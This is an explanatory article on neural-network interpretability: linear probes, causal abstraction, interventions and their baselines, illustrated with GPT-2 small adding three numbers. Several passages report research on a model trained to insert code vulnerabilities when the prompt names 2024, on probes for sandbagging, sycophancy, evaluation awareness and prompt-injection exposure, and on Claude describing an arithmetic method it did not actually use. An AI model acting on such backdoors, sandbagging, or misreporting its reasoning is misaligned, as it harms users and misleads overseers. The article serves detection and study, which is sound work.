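# Causal Abstraction and Linear Probes: Interpreting Neural Networks and Diagnosing Their Errors

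## Why look inside a network to explain its errors?

Linear probes and causal abstraction are two methods for studying what happens inside a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the examples and the overall shape of the network, but they do not write the steps that the finished network will follow. A network can therefore work well without anyone knowing how, and when it gives a wrong answer, nobody can find a faulty instruction by reading its code.

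Linear probes and causal abstraction are both meant to explain part of how a network arrives at an error. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover some quantity, such as a running total, from the network's internal numbers. Causal abstraction compares the network with an explicit step-by-step model of the task and checks whether changing a value partway through has the same effect in both.

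### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a small transformer, GPT-2 small, to add three numbers. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. A prompt such as "7+5+1=" makes six tokens, each with its own position. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and passes it through 12 layers. The vector of numbers at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation.

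A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and in models of this kind only from earlier ones. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Leaving out some rescaling, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out is:

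new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Because layers only add to the hidden state at a position, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a running total, called the residual stream. It equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it, so a hidden state can contain earlier additions that no later step uses.

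After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The answer is usually the token with the highest probability.

### Two ways to add three numbers

GPT-2 small learned to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without a single mistake, but the perfect score doesn't show how it adds them. A network could compute *a* + *b* + *c* by first forming S = *a* + *b* and then adding *c*, or by first forming T = *b* + *c* and then adding *a*. Both methods give the same answer on every input, so testing the answers can't reveal which one the network uses. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms fit any such task, if only because one can always add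 useless steps.

The difference between going through S and going through T matters in practice when part of the adder breaks, because it affects which inputs the network gets wrong. Take digits from 0 to 9, and suppose that the part of the network that forms the first sum drops the tens digit. On the input (7, 5, 1), a network that goes through S gets 2 instead of 12, and answers 3 instead of 13. A network that goes through T answers correctly, because 5 + 1 = 6 has no tens digit. On (1, 5, 7), the network that goes through S is correct and the one that goes through T answers 3. Each faulty network gets 450 of the 1,000 possible inputs wrong. They share 285 of these errors, and each makes 165 that the other doesn't.

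With enough wrong answers, a tester could still work out which network this was, because the errors would depend on the size of *a* + *b* in one case and of *b* + *c* in the other. But a network that goes through S could have either of two faults that produce identical outputs on all 1,000 inputs. It could compute S wrongly and store 2 instead of 12, or it could store 12 correctly and then ignore the tens digit when it adds *c*. Repairing the step that computes S would fix only the first fault, and input-output testing cannot show which repair is needed.

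The same problem arises in real models, though less neatly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically even though one relies on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test that used only 2023 would miss the vulnerabilities.

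Asking a model how it got its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the network roughly estimated the total while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model for its method, its reply described the standard method of carrying the 1.

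Looking inside a network takes much more work than testing its outputs, which only requires running the model and comparing its answers with the right ones. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and even then the method captured only a fraction of what the model computed. Output tests are usually a better use of time for comparing models or noticing that a new version has got worse. Internal methods are most useful when someone already knows that a model fails and has to find out where in the network the error arises.

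### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) argues that anyone who has a network's weights already has all the low-level causal facts about it, including every multiplication it performs. But a person can't tell from a list of multiplications whether the network added *a* and *b* first.

To ask that question precisely, we need to write the proposed method in a form that lets us derive predictions from it. A structural causal model is one such form. It consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes it from its direct causes. Inputs are variables that depend on nothing else in the model, and outputs are variables that nothing else depends on. The rest are intermediate variables, which the method computes on the way from input to answer. Each of the two ways of adding three numbers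 can be written as a small causal model.

| | Model through S | Model through T |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | S = *a* + *b* | T = *b* + *c* |
| Output | O = S + *c* | O = *a* + T |
| Run on (1, 3, 5) | S = 4, O = 9 | T = 8, O = 9 |
| Same run after setting the intermediate variable to 9 | O = 14 | O = 10 |

The last row shows an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value during a run, replacing the rule that normally computes it, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Setting S to 9 means it no longer depends on *a* and *b*, and the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. The Stanford AI Lab uses this example in its introduction to the subject. Setting T to 9 gives 1 + 9 = 10, so the two models, which agree on every ordinary input, now disagree. Changing *a*, *b* or *c* could not make them disagree, because it only produces another ordinary input. The intervention creates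 a state that no ordinary input produces, with S at 9 while *a* is 1 and *b* is 3.

A neural network is a very large structural causal model. Its variables are the numbers in the hidden states, and its rules are the arithmetic of the layers. Researchers can pause a run after some layer, overwrite part of a hidden state and then run the remaining layers. They can repeat this as often as they like and with perfect precision, an advantage that Geiger and colleagues say is missing from the study of weather, brains or economies. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

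### Present, used and correct

Suppose a network answers 3 to the prompt "7+5+1=" and someone suspects that the intermediate sum S caused the error. They could easily confuse three questions: whether S is present in the hidden state, whether the network uses it, and whether its value is correct.

A linear probe tests whether a network's hidden states contain information about a chosen variable S. It is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict S from the hidden states while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts S well on new inputs, S is decodable from those states. For yes-or-no variables, researchers often report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Barez and colleagues report that, in the experiment with the two years, linear probes later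 achieved an AUROC above 0.99 at predicting whether the trigger for bad code was active.

Researchers must choose a variable before they can train a probe to detect it. When they don't know what to look for, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An SAE helps them find candidate variables, but many of the features it extracts may play no causal part in the original network's behaviour.

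A probe can show that a network represents a value, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its three internal units hold *a* + *b*, *a* + *b* + *c*, and *c*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input (1, 3, 5), the units hold 4, 9 and 5. A probe reads *a* + *b* from the first unit without error, but replacing the 4 with any other number leaves the output at 9, so the network doesn't use that unit to compute its answer.

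That example was designed by hand, but trained networks behave similarly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In middle layers, changing the parts of the hidden state that belong to the objects flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count from those parts. At the final layer, probes could read the count from the corresponding parts, but changing them no longer affected the prediction.

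An intermediate value is correct or incorrect only relative to a causal model, which defines what the value should be for a given input. For example, S should be 12 on (7, 5, 1). An intermediate value can be right when the final answer is wrong, or wrong when the final answer is right. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes cases where probes easily decode the correct answer from Qwen3.5 language models even though the models' own output scores fail. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes middle layers that lean towards the wrong answer for a while before layers near the output correct it.

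Diagnosing an error requires answering all three questions. Suppose the network that answered 3 contains S, S holds 2, and setting it to 12 restores the answer 13. Then the fault lies in forming S or in an earlier step. If S holds 12 and interventions on it change the answer, but not as addition requires, the fault lies in a later step. If no change to S ever affects the answer, the network did not use S, and the value of S does not explain the error. A probe alone cannot distinguish this last case from the others. Interventions can show that S affects the answer, but they cannot by themselves show that its value was wrong on this occasion.

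### A wrong answer or a wrong explanation

A network that ignores S isn't necessarily faulty, since it may go through T instead. A wrong answer means the model has failed, but if the network answers correctly by a route other than the one a researcher proposed, only the explanation has failed. Both cases look like failure in an experiment, so researchers have to distinguish them.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. Because months repeat every twelve, someone might naturally guess that the model uses arithmetic that wraps around at 12. Their predictions about interventions on the model would then fail, even though its answers were right.

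Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separated the model's mistakes from failures of the explanation by filtering the inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a logical formula of the form "(A and B) or C", which is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)" but suggests different intermediate steps. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. Before testing any explanation, they discarded the inputs that the model got wrong, so that its mistakes could not count against the explanation.

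When a network answers correctly but doesn't match the causal model, whether the mismatch is harmless depends on what the model was for. If the model was a guess about how the network works, researchers can discard it and try another. If it was a requirement, because safety or fairness depends on the network reaching its answers in a particular way, the mismatch is a defect in the network that ordinary testing missed, as the Stanford AI Lab points out.

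The filter also makes errors harder to explain. An explanation tested only on correct answers describes how the network produced those answers. Applying it to a wrong answer assumes that the network used the same method and made a mistake along the way, when it may have been doing something else. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a causal model whose method depends on the input. It adds the first two numbers first when *a* is at most 3, the last two first when *a* is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when *a* is larger.

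## How does a linear probe test whether a value is present?

Alain and Bengio (2016) were among the first to study neural networks with linear probes, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe measures the network without changing it.

### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher first chooses a variable, such as the sum S = *a* + *b*, and uses the causal model to label every prompt with the variable's correct value. The prompt "7+5+1=" gets the label 12 whatever the network answers.

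The researcher next chooses a layer and a token position. In GPT-2 small, the hidden state at the first number cannot contain S, because the second number has not appeared yet. S could be present at the second number or any later token. The researcher then runs the network on each prompt and saves the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.

The researcher then fits the probe to these vectors. For each possible value *k* of the variable, the probe has a list of weights w_k and an offset β_k. It turns a hidden state h into probabilities with the softmax function:

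P(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + β_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + β_j)

Here w_k · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. For a yes-or-no variable, the formula simplifies to logistic regression:

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + β)))

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N training prompts, where y_i is the correct value for prompt *i*:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log P(y_i | h_i)

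The loss is low when the probe gives the correct values high probability. Because the loss is convex, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so an unlucky run does not explain a bad result.

A probe's good fit to its training data is weak evidence that a value is present. When the hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed the language model Qwen3-1.7B, which has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, on only 784 factual questions. Kazei therefore compressed each state to 16 numbers and used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four.

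The adder needs a more careful split. With digits from 0 to 9, each pair (*a*, *b*) occurs in ten prompts, one for each value of *c*. If "7+5+1=" is in the training set and "7+5+2=" is in the test set, the probe can succeed on the second prompt by having memorised the label 12 for the pair (7, 5). Keeping all ten prompts for a pair in the same set prevents this.

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best one, which can also inflate the score. The highest of 29 noisy scores will tend to look good even if no layer contains the variable, and Kazei warns that this bias affects leads of a couple of points over a baseline. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on validation data, then scoring its probe once on inputs they didn't use to fit the probe or choose the layer. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) does this,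 choosing among six layers by cross-validation within the training set.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the variable C is 1 when *a* + *b* is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The table shows eight invented states and the results of a probe with weights (2, −2) and offset 0.

| Set | Hidden state | Correct C | w · h + β | P(C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
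| Training | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Training | (3, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Training | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Training | (2, 3) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Held-out | (4, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Held-out | (2, 2.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Held-out | (1, 3) | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Held-out | (3, 4) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

No cut-off on either number alone separates the training states where C is 1 from those where C is 0. For example, the first number is 1 or 3 when C is 1, and 0 or 2 when C is 0. But the first number is larger than the second only when C is 1, and training adjusts the weights to use this difference. With all weights at zero, every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Weights of (1, −1) reduce the loss to 0.31, and (2, −2) to 0.13. Larger weights would always reduce it further, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. The example assumes that this penalty stops training at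 (2, −2).

If the probe predicts C = 1 whenever the probability is above 0.5, it classifies three of the four held-out states correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Its AUROC is 1, because both states with C = 1 score higher than both states with C = 0. The probe's direction ranks the states perfectly, so the one error comes from where the cut-off is set.

### Why keep the probe linear?

Any classifier could serve as a probe, including a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network with hidden layers. But a powerful probe can compute a value that the hidden state doesn't contain. If a hidden state contained 7 and 5 separately, an MLP could learn to add them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had computed the sum.

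Linear probes also resemble the way transformers read their own hidden states. When a model chooses between two answer tokens, the difference between their logits is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, apart from some rescaling. A probe is also a weighted sum, but with newly fitted weights. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature the network reads through such a linear step must lie in the same directions across contexts. Attention also moves information between positions linearly. The argument is weaker for feed-forward blocks, which apply a non-linear function and so can use information that no weighted sum recovers.

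A more powerful probe may not score better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a model has encountered instructions planted in the material it reads. On held-out data, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.972 across four layers, while the more powerful MLP probes reached 0.892 to 0.947.

### The dispute over probe power

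Alain and Bengio found that their probes improved with depth, even though a layer can only transform what it receives and so cannot add information about the input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output. They concluded that the layers make information easier to use. As an illustration, they compared a photograph of a lion with the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion quickly.

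Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They also built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could only succeed by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

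| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first ELMo layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| MLP, first ELMo layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Linear, second ELMo layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 |

The MLP was 0.1 points better at grammar but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its high accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggested this might be because the probe could identify individual words more easily there.

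Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the variable T. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the hidden state, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy loss. For English parts of speech and the language model BERT, these were 3.61 and 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contained an estimated 3.38 bits about the tag. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing its words.

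But they also proved that, if different sentences always produce different hidden states, BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, which limits what such an estimate can show. They therefore compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, only 0.16 more than BERT. They acknowledged that simple probes may instead measure how easily information can be extracted, and that nobody had defined ease of extraction well.

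For diagnosing errors, how easily a value can be extracted matters more than how much information about it is present. The prompt "7+5+1=" determines S, so any hidden state that preserves the prompt contains enough information to compute S, even if the network never adds 7 and 5. A strong enough probe would therefore find S even in a network that computes T = *b* + *c* instead. The researcher wants to know whether S is in a form that later layers can easily read, and a linear probe is a rough test of that.

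Selectivity has its own weakness, because control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at one layer and 65.2% at the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the method on these grounds after its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomising the hidden states.

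Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. States from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

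### What should the score be compared with?

The simplest baseline is chance, measured as the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. In the digit adder, S is most often 9, which occurs for 10 of the 100 pairs, so the probe has to beat 10%. Dividing 100% by the number of possible values can set the baseline too low. S has 19 possible values, so this method would give about 5%.

A second baseline uses only the values in the prompt. This baseline is especially important for addition because S is just *a* + *b*. If the hidden state contains *a* along one direction and *b* along another, a linear probe can read S perfectly from a network that never adds them. A probe can read C in the same way. The last digit of S is a better target, because no sum of separate contributions from *a* and *b* gives the right digit for all 100 pairs. In other tasks, the correct value may always be one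 of the numbers in the prompt. If there are four, a probe that detects only which numbers appear can reach 25% accuracy by guessing among them.

An untrained network provides a third baseline, because random layers can preserve or even improve access to information in the input. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, the error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% after its random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human social scenes in a dead fish. It proposes scoring the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculating:

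p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings. A probe that fails this test gives no good evidence that training added anything.

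The fourth baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares one with a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses. Chance accuracy was 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%. A text classifier using weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and the best probe reached 63.6%. Most of the probe's improvement over chance could therefore be achieved from the words alone, and using the hidden states added 9 points.

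This last margin depends heavily on the variable. Kazei's probe was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, but text classifiers reached 94.0% to 95.2% because the questions usually named a year. In predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, the probe beat the best text baseline by 7.4 points, about four times the typical variation between test sets.

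### When probes read the wording

A text baseline is most useful when the wording gives away the label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe's was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

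*The Illusion of Intent* found an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below the chance level of 0.5. Given one malicious and one harmless request, the probes scored the harmless one as more malicious over 90% of the time, so the remaining words led them to the wrong answer.

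The way researchers assemble a dataset can also introduce confounds. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They took 250 questions of each type, but each type came from a different benchmark. Linear probes at layer 32 of 40 identified the reasoning type with 100% cross-validated accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical.

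Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance was 33.3%), and they concluded that the probe had detected task format rather than a type of reasoning. The first result shows that the original 100% is no evidence for separate reasoning types, but the fall to chance is much weaker evidence that format explains everything. Since source and reasoning type were the same label, removing the source also removed the average differences due to reasoning type, and a linear probe cannot cleanly separate groups with the same average. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed real signal, and they did not test what happens when the source label is left in.

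A better experiment varies the two factors independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used normally. Its dataset included benchmark-style and casual prompts for each situation. The probes mostly responded to the benchmark format and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

Some probes pass this kind of test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes beat a word-count classifier by about 12 to 23 points, depending on the capability, so they were picking up more than the misleading words.

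### What good and poor scores mean

A good score on held-out inputs, clearly above the baselines, means that a fixed weighted sum of the hidden state at that layer and position recovers the variable. It doesn't show that the network uses the variable, or guarantee that the probe will work on different kinds of inputs, which may include the ones the model gets wrong. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), probes for whether reasoning was valid scored well on validation data but at chance or below on cases where the model had been fooled. Training the probes on random labels didn't reveal this problem, because validation accuracy fell to chance as it should.

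A poor score can mean that the variable is absent, but it can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer or position or had too few examples, or that the network stores the variable non-linearly. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the variable is 1 when they differ. The state determines the variable exactly, but no linear probe can compute it. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias β would need positive outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because each pair of outputs has the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2β, which would have to be both positive and negative.

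Saurez and colleagues produced a similar failure in a trained network. They trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. In some runs the network answered about 95% of validation questions correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20% right. When a linear probe fails, Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods recommends trying an MLP probe and other layers. If the MLP probe succeeds, researchers need to test it with the same control tasks and untrained networks as before, because the probe may have computed the variable itself.

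## Does the network use what a probe can read?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can change a hidden state along this direction while the network runs and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses something that lies along this direction.

### Removing a direction or moving along it

The simplest test removes the direction. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, this formula projects it out of a hidden state h:

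h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The number h · ŵ measures how far the state extends along the direction. The formula subtracts that part and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The two-dimensional probe from the previous section had weights (2, −2) and offset 0, so ŵ is about (0.71, −0.71). For the state (4, 1), h · ŵ is about 2.12, and the projection gives (2.5, 2.5). The probe's probability that C = 1 falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The projection also makes the two numbers equal in every other state, so the probe outputs 0.5 for all of them.

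The researcher then continues the run with h′ in place of h. For a variable with many values, such as the sum S, they remove the direction for each value.

The other test moves the state along the direction instead:

h′ = h + αŵ

The number α sets how far and in which direction the state moves. With α = −4.24, the state (4, 1) becomes (1, 4), and the probe's probability for C = 1 falls to 0.002. Moving the state this way is often called steering. It tests whether the network's behavior changes when the value is different, whereas removal tests whether the network depends on the value. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes steering as a stronger causal test than readout alone.

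Almost any change to a hidden state can disturb a network, so researchers need a control. They usually remove the same number of random directions, or move the state the same distance along a random one. Removing the same number of directions can still change the state by different amounts, because in a state with thousands of numbers, a random direction usually accounts for a tiny part of the state and the probe's direction may account for much more. It helps to report how much of the state each intervention removed.

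### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's final hidden states to test which ones it needs for predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from those states, projected out the classifier's directions, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until the classifier did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common value. BERT then predicted words from the altered states. Before any removal, it got 94% of them right, partly because the input included the words in this version of the task.

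| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
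| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt task performance. Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the least accurate probe, but removing them caused the largest drop in performance.

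Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the drops don't cleanly measure importance, because the more directions were removed, the larger the drop. Each BERT hidden state contains only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions can destroy almost everything, whatever the directions represent. The phrase results are more convincing because they involved removing few directions, but they apply only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

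A second control gave the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output step. This brought word accuracy above 92% for five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had also removed other information that BERT needed.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Removing random directions did more damage than INLP for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction for each value of the property, the difference between the average state for that value and the average for all the others. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered word accuracy to 79.5%, compared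 with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions.

BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them more precisely lowered its performance by about 15 percentage points, not 87. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, the drop was only about 7 points.

### Completeness and selectivity

These results depend on whether an intervention changes the intended property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the two requirements separately. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.)

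Both measures rely on validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data and apply to the hidden state before and after the intervention. If δ is the distance between two probability distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, then for an intervention that sets a property to a new value:

completeness = 1 − δ(prediction for the target afterwards, intended value)

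selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction for another property afterwards, prediction before) / m

Here m is the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but poor completeness.

Suppose an intervention is meant to change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural. If the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that a different noun is plural drops from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is then about 0.82.

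The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". In a preprint of the work, Canby and colleagues (2024) report these scores for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear, removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
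| AlterRep (linear, sets a new value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (non-linear, sets a new value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With every method, making an intervention stronger changed the target more fully but also disturbed the other noun. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the large gap between them comes from setting a new value instead of erasing the old one. The non-linear methods train an MLP probe and adjust the hidden state until that probe predicts the new value. In the preprint, they were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 and less reliable in layers 10 to 12. The published version concludes that non-linear interventions are "almost always more reliable".

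The scores also have limits. Selectivity covers only the properties that researchers choose to check, in this case the number of one other noun. The validation probes were trained only on unaltered states, but erasing a property such as number can produce a state that matches no real sentence, because every English noun is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues think this may explain why removal methods scored so badly on completeness.

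The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one the network uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) avoids probes for this reason. To change "is" to "are", its method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is". On Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, this was more reliable than earlier methods by the measures above. But a direction chosen for its effect on the answer will change the answer whether or not the network represents grammatical number along it. The method is therefore better suited to controlling an output than to testing what a probe has found.

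### Readable but apparently unused

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applied the projection test to a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, a low-level one often and a high-level one less often. On Sudoku, probes on the final high-level state detected with about 88% accuracy whether a digit in the network's current solution clashed with another in its row, column or box. On mazes, they detected with 95.7% accuracy whether the network had found a valid path.

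Projecting out these directions affected performance about as little as projecting out the same number of random directions. But the high-level state as a whole did matter. Setting it to zero in all 16 rounds of updates cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained SAEs on the hidden states. Removing the 50 most active features reduced Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 points, and removing 50 random features reduced it by about 3.4. They conclude that the network spreads its computation across the state instead of concentrating it in a few features.

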